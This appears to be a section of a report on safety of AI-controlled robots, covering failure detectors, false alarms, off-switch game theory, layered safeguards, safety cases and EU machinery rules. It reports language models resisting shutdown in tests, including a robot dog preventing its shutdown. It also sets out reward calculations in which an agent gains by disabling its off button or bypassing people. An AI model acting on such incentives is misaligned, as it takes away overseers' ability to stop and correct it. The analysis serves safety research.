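Podolinsky and colleagues also set thresholds that must meet both a target for false alarms and a target for failures caught in time. If no threshold passes a statistical test for both, the method returns none. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the target. When the method returned a threshold, the false-alarm target held in every experiment with familiar tasks and in 40% to 86% of those with new ones. The usual conformal methods always return a threshold, but on new tasks that threshold met the false-alarm target in at most 21% of experiments.

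Like progress rewards, these detectors miss harm that doesn't make the task fail, so they wouldn't raise an alarm if the robot delivered the soup but passed too close to the child.

### Why most alarms would be false

In a home, dangerous actions should be rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is unsafe, and a detector catches 95% of unsafe actions and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. The table shows what happens over 100,000 actions.

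| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 4,995 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are real. Catching every unsafe action would barely raise that share. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

The 5% in this example isn't unusually high. In Karli and colleagues' tests, the network trained on step-by-step labels triggered requests for help at 4.7% of the steps in successful runs.

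Laboratory tests hide the problem of false alarms because robots fail so often in them. Qin and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded in only 6.91% of attempts on one set of simulated tasks. A detector that raised an alarm on every attempt would have been right 93% of the time. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58% to 71% of VLA-TuG's alarms are real, depending on the target. But about 58% of the runs in that data failed, so raising an alarm on every run would match the lower figure. If only one run in 20 failed, the guaranteed minimum of 71% would fall to about 9% at the same error rates.

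A second check can remove many false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about a quarter of the remaining alarms are real. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they use the same camera. The second check also takes time, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a delay can make even a correct decision ineffective.

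### What people do with the alarms

Suppose one person supervises five robots that each carry out 100 actions an hour. With the error rates above, that person gets about 25 false alarms an hour and one real alarm every two hours.

People learn to ignore alarms like these. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were real. If supervisors did the same when 2% of alarms were real, they would respond to one alarm in 50 and miss nearly all the real ones. This extrapolates from an experiment with much more reliable alarms, but a supervisor who gets 25 false alarms an hour would probably start dismissing them.

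A person who watches the robot continuously can still miss its failures. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, and they began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour. Someone watching a robot that seldom fails has a similar task.

Most of the evidence on takeover times comes from automated driving. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a driving simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when asked to do so without an emergency. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a device or looking at something else. A remote supervisor may need longer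 than a driver, who is already in the car.

A robot walking at 0.5 metres a second covers about 1 metre in 1.9 seconds and almost 13 metres in 25.7 seconds. It therefore has to move to a safe state by itself as soon as the alarm goes off, using whichever fallback suits the situation, and only then ask for help. The person's response time then affects how long the task takes much more than it affects the danger during the wait.

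A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows what can happen when a system relies on the person instead. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, an Uber test car's sensors detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly misclassified her, and the car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it hit her. The safety driver had been looking at a phone until about one second before the crash. An attentive driver might have had enough time to react in the 5.6 seconds, but the alert came too late for anyone to respond.

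Researchers usually judge robot failure detectors by when they raise an alarm, and seldom by how quickly or correctly people respond. The information in the request probably matters too. A person can answer "kitchen table or coffee table?" from another room, but if the alarm only gives a high failure score, they have to work out what is wrong. VLA-TuG names the likely type of failure, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object, but on the real arm with a new task it was only 8% more accurate than always naming the most common type.

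## Whether a robot has reason to let itself be switched off

When a robot asks for help, the person may decide that it should stop altogether. Some AI researchers worry that the robot might resist, because a program that pursues a goal gets less reward if someone stops it before it reaches the goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

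A robot can have reason to disable its off button even without a survival instinct. Suppose it earns 10 points for delivering soup, there is a 30% chance that someone will press the button on the way, and the reward doesn't cover the button itself. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 points on average and disabling it first is worth 10, so the highest-reward policy is to disable it. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

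### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a robot does better by leaving its switch alone. In their game, the robot is considering an action and has three options:

- act immediately, bypassing the person;
- tell the person what it plans to do and wait, so that they can allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off.

The robot tries to get the best outcome for the person but is unsure what that is. The person can judge the action but couldn't have written down a correct reward in advance. The game has one round, the robot loses nothing by waiting, and the person's decision is its only source of further information about what they want.

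Suppose the robot is about to carry the soup past the child. There is an 80% chance that the family would be happy with this, making it worth 10 points, and a 20% chance that they would find it far too dangerous, making it worth −20.

| Option | If the family approves (80%) | If the family objects (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who always judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 8 |

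Waiting is worth 4 points more than acting because the person prevents a 20-point loss in one case in five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and that it gains whenever it considers both outcomes possible. The gain comes from the information in the person's decision. If the button went off at random, waiting could never be worth more than the better of the other two options.

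### People who press at the wrong time

Real people make mistakes. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

With an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 6.8 points, so it is still better than acting without asking. With an error rate of one in three, its value falls to 4 points, and at higher error rates the robot does better by acting.

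Waiting loses value mainly when the person presses the button needlessly. Someone who never presses it lets every action through, so waiting is worth 4 points, the same as acting. But someone who stops every bad action and more than half of the good ones brings the average below 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone to show the child a big red off switch. By the same reasoning, a household robot would do better to ignore a toddler who plays with its button. An ordinary emergency stop works for anyone who presses it. That will interrupt some deliveries, but it also protects a child who presses the button because the robot is hurting them.

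Whether the robot should wait depends on its own confidence as well as the person's reliability. If it is 99% sure that the family approves, acting is worth 9.7 points and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so acting is better once the person's error rate, e, reaches 2%. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting and loses if the person might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person to be irrational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

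Designers could make the robot less certain. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the facts.

Delay also reduces the benefit of waiting for an answer. If each second subtracts 0.1 points because the soup is getting cold, a 40-second wait cancels the 4-point advantage even when the person always judges correctly.

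### When the robot has information the person lacks

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI assistant has code that would delete some files for a user. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely, and the two can't share what they know. The table shows what running the code is worth in each case.

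| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, so the best policy sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user. Running the older code can lose at most 1 point, but a user who can't tell it from the newer code would block it on exactly the computers where it works.

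A robot could be in a similar position if its wrist camera shows something that the person across the room can't see. If the robot can tell the person everything it has observed, it can safely leave the decision to them. But Garber and colleagues also found games in which giving the person somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, made the assistant defer less.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists conditions under which an agent that learns a person's values will shut down when it should. They include the agent knowing what the person has observed and the person never asking for an unneeded shutdown, both of which are hard to guarantee in a family kitchen.

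### When the reward is wrong

In all these games, bypassing the person is in the person's own interest, because the robot is trying to maximize the right thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the robot is trying to maximize the wrong thing. Suppose a programmer leaves out a minus sign, so that the robot counts the dangerous outcome as +20 instead of −20. It calculates that acting is worth 12 points and that a press of the button can only lower this. The robot is still uncertain about what the family wants, but, as with inverse reward design, it can only consider possibilities that its designers included.

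In Carey's example, the reward has a sign error 10% of the time, and in half of those cases the robot causes a loss of 50 points. The average loss is therefore 2.5 points, while the most the person can earn is 2. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the person can earn an average of 0.9 points. But if the robot can avoid situations in which the command works, the faulty version avoids them and the losses return.

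Designers might try to remove a robot's motive to avoid being stopped by giving it points for shutting down. If a delivery is worth 10 points and a shutdown 12, the robot does best to get itself shut down. If both are worth 10, it has no reason to prefer either, and something trivial can decide which it chooses. Carey shows that the button works if avoiding it leaves the robot slightly worse off, and fails if avoiding it brings a slight benefit, such as spare parts from the button.

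*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI agent might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. Either would weaken its reason to wait.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers the difficulty overstated, at least as an argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He notes that a request to stop is evidence that the family objects. Suppose they shout "stop" 90% of the time when they object to the robot's action and 5% of the time when they approve. After a shout, the chance that they object rises from 20% to 82%, and the value of carrying on falls from 4 points to about −14.5. A robot that cares about their wishes would then choose to stop. This is a good reply to the argument that every goal-directed system will resist shutdown. It doesn't answer Carey, because a robot with the wrong sign in its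 reward would treat the same shout as a reason to continue.

Thorstad also warns that some remedies make agents less capable. One method trains agents to be neutral about how long they run. In a simple grid game, an agent can press a button to get more time to collect coins, but a neutral agent presses it in only half of its games. The more coins the extra time would bring, the more the agent misses when it doesn't press the button.

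### Keeping interruptions out of what the robot learns

A robot can also learn to avoid interruptions through trial and error, without reasoning about its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore average 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

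Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. The robot should then learn the task as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm:

- *Q-learning* estimates the value of a situation from the best action available there. A robot that a person has stopped outside still records that it could have carried a box, so its estimate for going outside stays close to 1.
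- *Sarsa* uses the action that actually came next, including forced stops, so its estimate falls towards 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having it use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

Their proofs also require that interruptions leave the robot enough chances to explore. They left open whether all algorithms can be adapted so easily, including policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. This matters because developers often use such methods to train VLAs.

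In the off-switch game, the robot should learn from a press of the button that its action was bad, whereas a safely interruptible robot should learn nothing from it. Learning nothing is right if someone stopped the robot because of rain. It is wrong if the family stopped the robot because it was carrying soup past the child, since it would take the same route the next day. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already written a correct reward, so the robot has nothing to learn from the stop. A developer who wants a robot to handle both cases would have to record why someone pressed the button and correct the reward using only the presses that were a response to a bad action.

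### Language models in control of robots

The models that run today's robots don't usually calculate the value of each option before responding to a stop command, so the theory can't predict what they will do. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

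Tests without robots offer some clues to the cause. Thorstad discusses one by Schlatter and colleagues, in which the three most capable of 13 models continued with their task in 88% to 95% of trials despite a warning that they would be shut down. When the prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in a similar test. The model resisted shutdown in order to complete what it took to be its main goal, and it stopped resisting when the prompt clearly stated that shutdown took priority. This suggests that confusion about instructions explains much of the behaviour, at least in that model. Developers should therefore state the priority explicitly. But the instruction is still a rule in a prompt, and a model that misunderstands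 or overlooks it can be just as hard to stop as one that acts to preserve itself.

### What a separate stop circuit solves

In their slides for *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues say that stopping a system can be expensive and that it can be hard to tell whether a stop is necessary. They treat these as ordinary engineering problems, unlike the extraordinary problem that the system may act to prevent the stop.

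An independent stop circuit removes most of the problem. It can brake the motors without relying on any AI model, so once the signal arrives, the model's reward doesn't affect whether the robot stops. Carey recommends a similar design, in which a small verified module overrides everything else. Carey adds that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or damage the module, and a slight incentive to keep it.

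That second requirement is harder to meet in a robot than in a chatbot because a robot can move. It could leave the range of a wireless stop button or stand where nobody can reach the button on its back. Engineers can make the robot stop whenever it loses the signal, so that it gains nothing by leaving the range, and they can put buttons in several places. But if training counts every stop as lost reward, the robot may still learn to work where people are less likely to interrupt it, so safe interruptibility remains useful even when the stop circuit works perfectly.

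The circuit also doesn't ensure that anyone presses the button in time. Anthropic describes an exercise in which a team programmed a robot dog with help from the company's model Claude. The team told the robot to walk forward at 1 metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than 5 metres away. The organizer grabbed the robot and switched it off before it did any damage. The robot didn't resist, but the stop worked only because someone was close enough and reacted within a few seconds.

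Sometimes nobody realizes that a stop is needed. Carey and Everitt therefore set a stricter standard than obedience, which they call *shutdown instructability*. As *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarizes it, the agent must also ensure that someone issues the stop command whenever carrying on would do more harm than good. The robot with the soup would have to tell an adult in the next room that a child is in its path, because the adult would otherwise have no reason to press the button.

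People may also hesitate when they do see a problem. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of reactions to a robot's shutdown, found that participants interpreted its standard turn-off movement in dramatically negative terms. The paper also cites two other experiments. In the first, from 2007, people were more reluctant to switch off a robot that seemed intelligent and agreeable. In the second, from 2024, people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to comply when a robot asked them not to turn it off. These studies didn't involve emergencies, where people would probably act faster.

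## How the safeguards work together and fail together

People's hesitation to press a stop button matters less if another safeguard would stop the robot anyway. Developers therefore combine several safeguards and expect each to catch some of what the others miss. Google DeepMind compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard causes an accident only if it gets through every slice.

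### Which layers are learned and which are certified

Google DeepMind's semantic layer is learned. The embodied reasoning model uses what it learned in training to judge whether a task is dangerous.

Some of the physical layer also works through a learned model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new VLA on 10 November 2026. According to a Chinese news report on the release, IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, a steering mechanism guides the robot away from physical hazards while the model runs. In Google's evaluation, this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. The report gives no starting rates, so the second figure could mean a rise from 20% to 29% or from 60% to 86%. Neither figure is a performance level like those engineers calculate for a stop circuit.

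Any certified part comes with the robot. Google DeepMind says it hasn't tested its models on every make of robot, and that customers are responsible for using the models and any equipment safely. The operational layer consists of people and procedures.

*PhyAgentOS* (2026) describes a research system with a similar division. Before the robot starts, a supervisor program checks that the chosen skill, policy and robot are compatible and that the settings permit the task. Other software limits how instructions become commands, and a component called SafetyGuard limits which commands can be sent. Heartbeat monitoring restricts the robot when a component or connection fails. PhyAgentOS treats the robot's own safeguards as the innermost and most authoritative layer, so a certified stop would still override the AI agent.

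### What independence is worth

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of hazards. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same hazard 0.1% of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that 2% of hazards defeat all three through a shared cause, such as a blinded camera, and that the safeguards are independent for the other 98%:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of unsafe actions. If they fail independently, all three miss the same action 0.1% of the time. If a shared cause also disables all three in 2% of cases, the combined miss rate rises to about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same 10% miss rate would lower it only to 2.0% if the shared cause disables that one too, whereas halving how often the shared cause occurs would lower it to 1.1%.

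Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any parts, because some hazards are harder to detect than others. Suppose three safeguards each miss 1% of the easier half of hazards and 19% of the harder half, for an average of 10%. If their misses are independent within each half, 0.34% of hazards get past all three, compared with 0.1% if all hazards were equally hard to detect.

False alarms add up too. If three independent safeguards each stop 5% of safe actions, together they stop about 14%.

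### Parts that several safeguards share

| Shared part | What can fail together | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Planner, checker, camera-based filter and failure detector | A laser scanner or contact sensor |
| Base model | Planner and checker | A different model, or a check by an ordinary program |
| Power supply | Computers, cameras and motors | A backup battery for balance and the last-resort action |
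| Network | Planner and checker in a data centre, remote operator | A timer on the robot that starts a local fallback |

ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports an experiment by the company Robocurve in which five AI models controlling a two-armed robot attempted dangerous instructions in 81 of 300 trials with normal camera images and 263 of 300 with blurred ones. The report doesn't mention a checker, but one that received the same blurred images would probably also have missed more of the danger.

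Google's embodied reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, has several safety roles. According to Parada, it plans the task, can refuse unsafe tool calls and can trigger a stop when someone comes too close. If it mistakes a toddler for a cushion, all three functions may fail. A second model could help, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

Developers also have to decide how closely to connect a safeguard to the system it checks. Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoid robots that interprets sensor data and stops the robot when conditions aren't safe. Amit Goel, a senior director at Nvidia, told the Wall Street Journal (in an article republished by Mint) that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often, and that Nvidia's software can run them together. Sermanet and colleagues instead proposed a physically separate safety brain. A close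 connection gives the safeguard more information about what the robot is doing, but it can create more ways for a single fault to affect both systems. Goel's description doesn't specify which parts of Nvidia's system are certified.

A power failure stops many bolted-down robot arms, but in a walking robot it can simultaneously disable the planner, the cameras and the motors that keep the robot upright.

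A robot that loses its network connection can keep moving without some of its checks. Google DeepMind supplies ER 2 over the internet, but its On-Device VLA can run without a connection. A robot that used both could keep carrying the soup after losing contact with ER 2, which was monitoring for the child. San Francisco's power cut affected Waymo's cars similarly, because it switched off the traffic lights and overloaded the remote staff at the same time.

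Written rules can also cause safeguards to fail together. In Zhu and colleagues' safety system, LEASH, the planner and three checkpoints all use the same safety policy. If the policy doesn't mention steam burns, none of them has a rule about steam.

### Tests with and without safeguards

Ahn and colleagues' AutoRT experiment tested the removal of layers on a small scale by giving safety rules to the planner, the filter, both or neither. When the planner had no rules, giving them to the filter cut the number of unsuitable tasks it accepted from 29 to 6. When the planner already had the rules, the number fell only from 13 to 5, whereas removing the same share as before would have left about 3. These counts are too small to rule out chance, but they fit the idea that tasks that get past one set of rules are also harder for the next check to catch.

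Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH with general-purpose models controlling a robot arm. A *task gate* checks the instruction, an *action gate* checks each proposed action, and a *commit gate* checks again just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something. Each gate uses a fast model to produce a safety score and rejects anything that scores at or below a threshold. The table shows the share of 276 simulated runs that ended in actual or potential harm.

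| Planner | Without LEASH | With LEASH | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 36% |

The same safeguards removed very different shares of the harm depending on the planner, so developers can't measure a layer's miss rate once and use it to calculate the risk of every system. Gemini 4 Argon seemed to ignore the safety policy in some runs. GPT-6 Luna proposed more unsafe actions, and some of them passed the gates. LEASH raised the rate of safe successes for all four planners, so false alarms didn't cancel out the benefit. It added 1.66% to the average running time for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

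With LEASH, four of five planners caused no harm in 13 runs each on a real robot arm. Thirteen runs without harm are still compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. With or without LEASH, those four planners never safely completed the two tasks of moving a knife around a person's hand and handing a knife over.

Zhu and colleagues analysed the logged decisions instead of removing the gates and the shared policy one at a time, because they considered a full set of such tests too costly. In simulation, the task gate blocked about half of the unsafe goals, and the stronger planners refused the rest. But we can't tell from the logs what those planners would have done without the policy in their prompts. Testing one planner with each of the four components left out in turn would take 1,104 runs. At the reported average of $0.79 and 249 seconds per run, that comes to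 about $870 and 76 hours, plus the work of judging every run by hand. That seems affordable for a large developer.

Other tests measure the whole system, not each safeguard separately. IT之家 reports that Apollo 2, running Gemini Robotics 2.5, picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, but gives no count of stops or close calls. A system with a high success rate can still behave unsafely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a benchmark in which policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time were unsafe in 18% to 28% of simulated runs.

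None of these experiments switches off one robot's semantic, physical and operational safeguards in turn. Testing every combination of four safeguards would require 16 versions of the system. Researchers would need to test each version against the same hazards and add faults that could affect several safeguards at once, such as a covered camera, a disconnected network or a low supply voltage. They would also need harmless scenes to count false alarms.

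A test of combined safeguards should record what each one would have done even if another had already stopped the robot. If two safeguards each miss 100 of 1,000 hazards, they should both miss about 10 of the same hazards by chance. If they both missed 40 of the same hazards, that would mean they share a weakness.

If all the safeguards together miss 2.1% of hazards, staging 142 hazards would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 hazards without a failure. Simulation could provide some of these. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a video model that can be used to look for violations of safety constraints. Researchers checked the model against more than 1,600 real trials with a two-armed robot. A generated video can't test a brake or a battery, so some of the testing still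 needs hardware.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, lists safety cases among the main methods for preventing unsafe decisions in open environments. It lists older methods, such as hazard analysis and redundancy, for component failures.

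The developer starts with a claim about the whole robot, such as "this robot can carry hot soup in a home with a toddler", and divides it into claims that evidence can support or refute.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it hits the child | Certified scanner and measured stopping distances | The child crawls below the scanner's beam |
| The planner keeps the soup away from the child | Tests in similar homes, with children of different ages and in poor light | The developer replaces the model |
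| A single fault doesn't disable both safeguards | Tests with a covered camera, no network or low voltage | Both turn out to use the same power supply |
| An adult can take over | Timed trials with ordinary users | The adult is in another room |

The safety case for a learned component needs evidence from the conditions in which people will use it. It must also specify the exact version tested and which changes require new tests. This is harder when another company runs the model. A robot maker that uses ER 2 over the internet would need Google to keep the tested version available or give notice before changing it.

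Layering can reduce how much the developer has to prove about the learned part. Suppose the child gets into danger once every 100 hours, and the target is at most one scalding per million hours. The safeguards together can then miss at most one dangerous situation in 10,000. If the scanner and stop circuit miss one in 1,000, the planner has to handle at least nine out of ten of those misses. Twenty-nine representative tests without a failure would support that success rate with 95% confidence, compared with about 30,000 if the planner had to meet the target alone.

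But all 29 tests must use situations that the scanner misses, such as a child crawling below its beam. If the developers test the planner on ordinary scenes and multiply its miss rate by the scanner's, they assume that the two fail independently, which the safety case is supposed to prove.

### Rules for AI in safety functions

International standards bodies are working on how to assess AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, covers three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. In the soup example, a neural network that triggers the protective stop is the first case, and a laser scanner that overrides the VLA is the second.

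A series of technical specifications with the same title, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to BSI, the guidance applies to all types of AI unless otherwise stated, includes details on machine learning and covers how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC registered the project for Part 1 in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026. The series has no date of application of its own, because a technical specification is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

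The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that makers get no transition period in which they can choose between the old and new rules. A robot placed on the market on 19 January must meet the old Machinery Directive, and one placed there the next day must meet the regulation.

Makers can assess many kinds of machine themselves, but a summary from the European Parliament lists six categories that need assessment by an independent body. Two of them concern machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. The other covers machines with such systems built in, unless the system's maker has already placed it on the market separately.

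The regulation doesn't expressly mention AI, but the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* interprets it as covering AI-based safety systems. It's less clear whether a neural network counts as "self-evolving" if it stopped learning before the robot left the factory. *The new European Machinery Regulation*, from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), says harmonised standards and national provisions will spell out the requirements in more detail.

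Whether a learned component falls into either of these two categories depends on what it does. A planner that only chooses the route for the soup probably doesn't, but a neural network that alone decides when to trigger the protective stop probably does. A maker can probably avoid this assessment by leaving the required stop to a conventional scanner and using the AI model only to trigger extra stops. The regulation therefore gives makers a practical reason to keep learned models out of the functions that people rely on to prevent injury.
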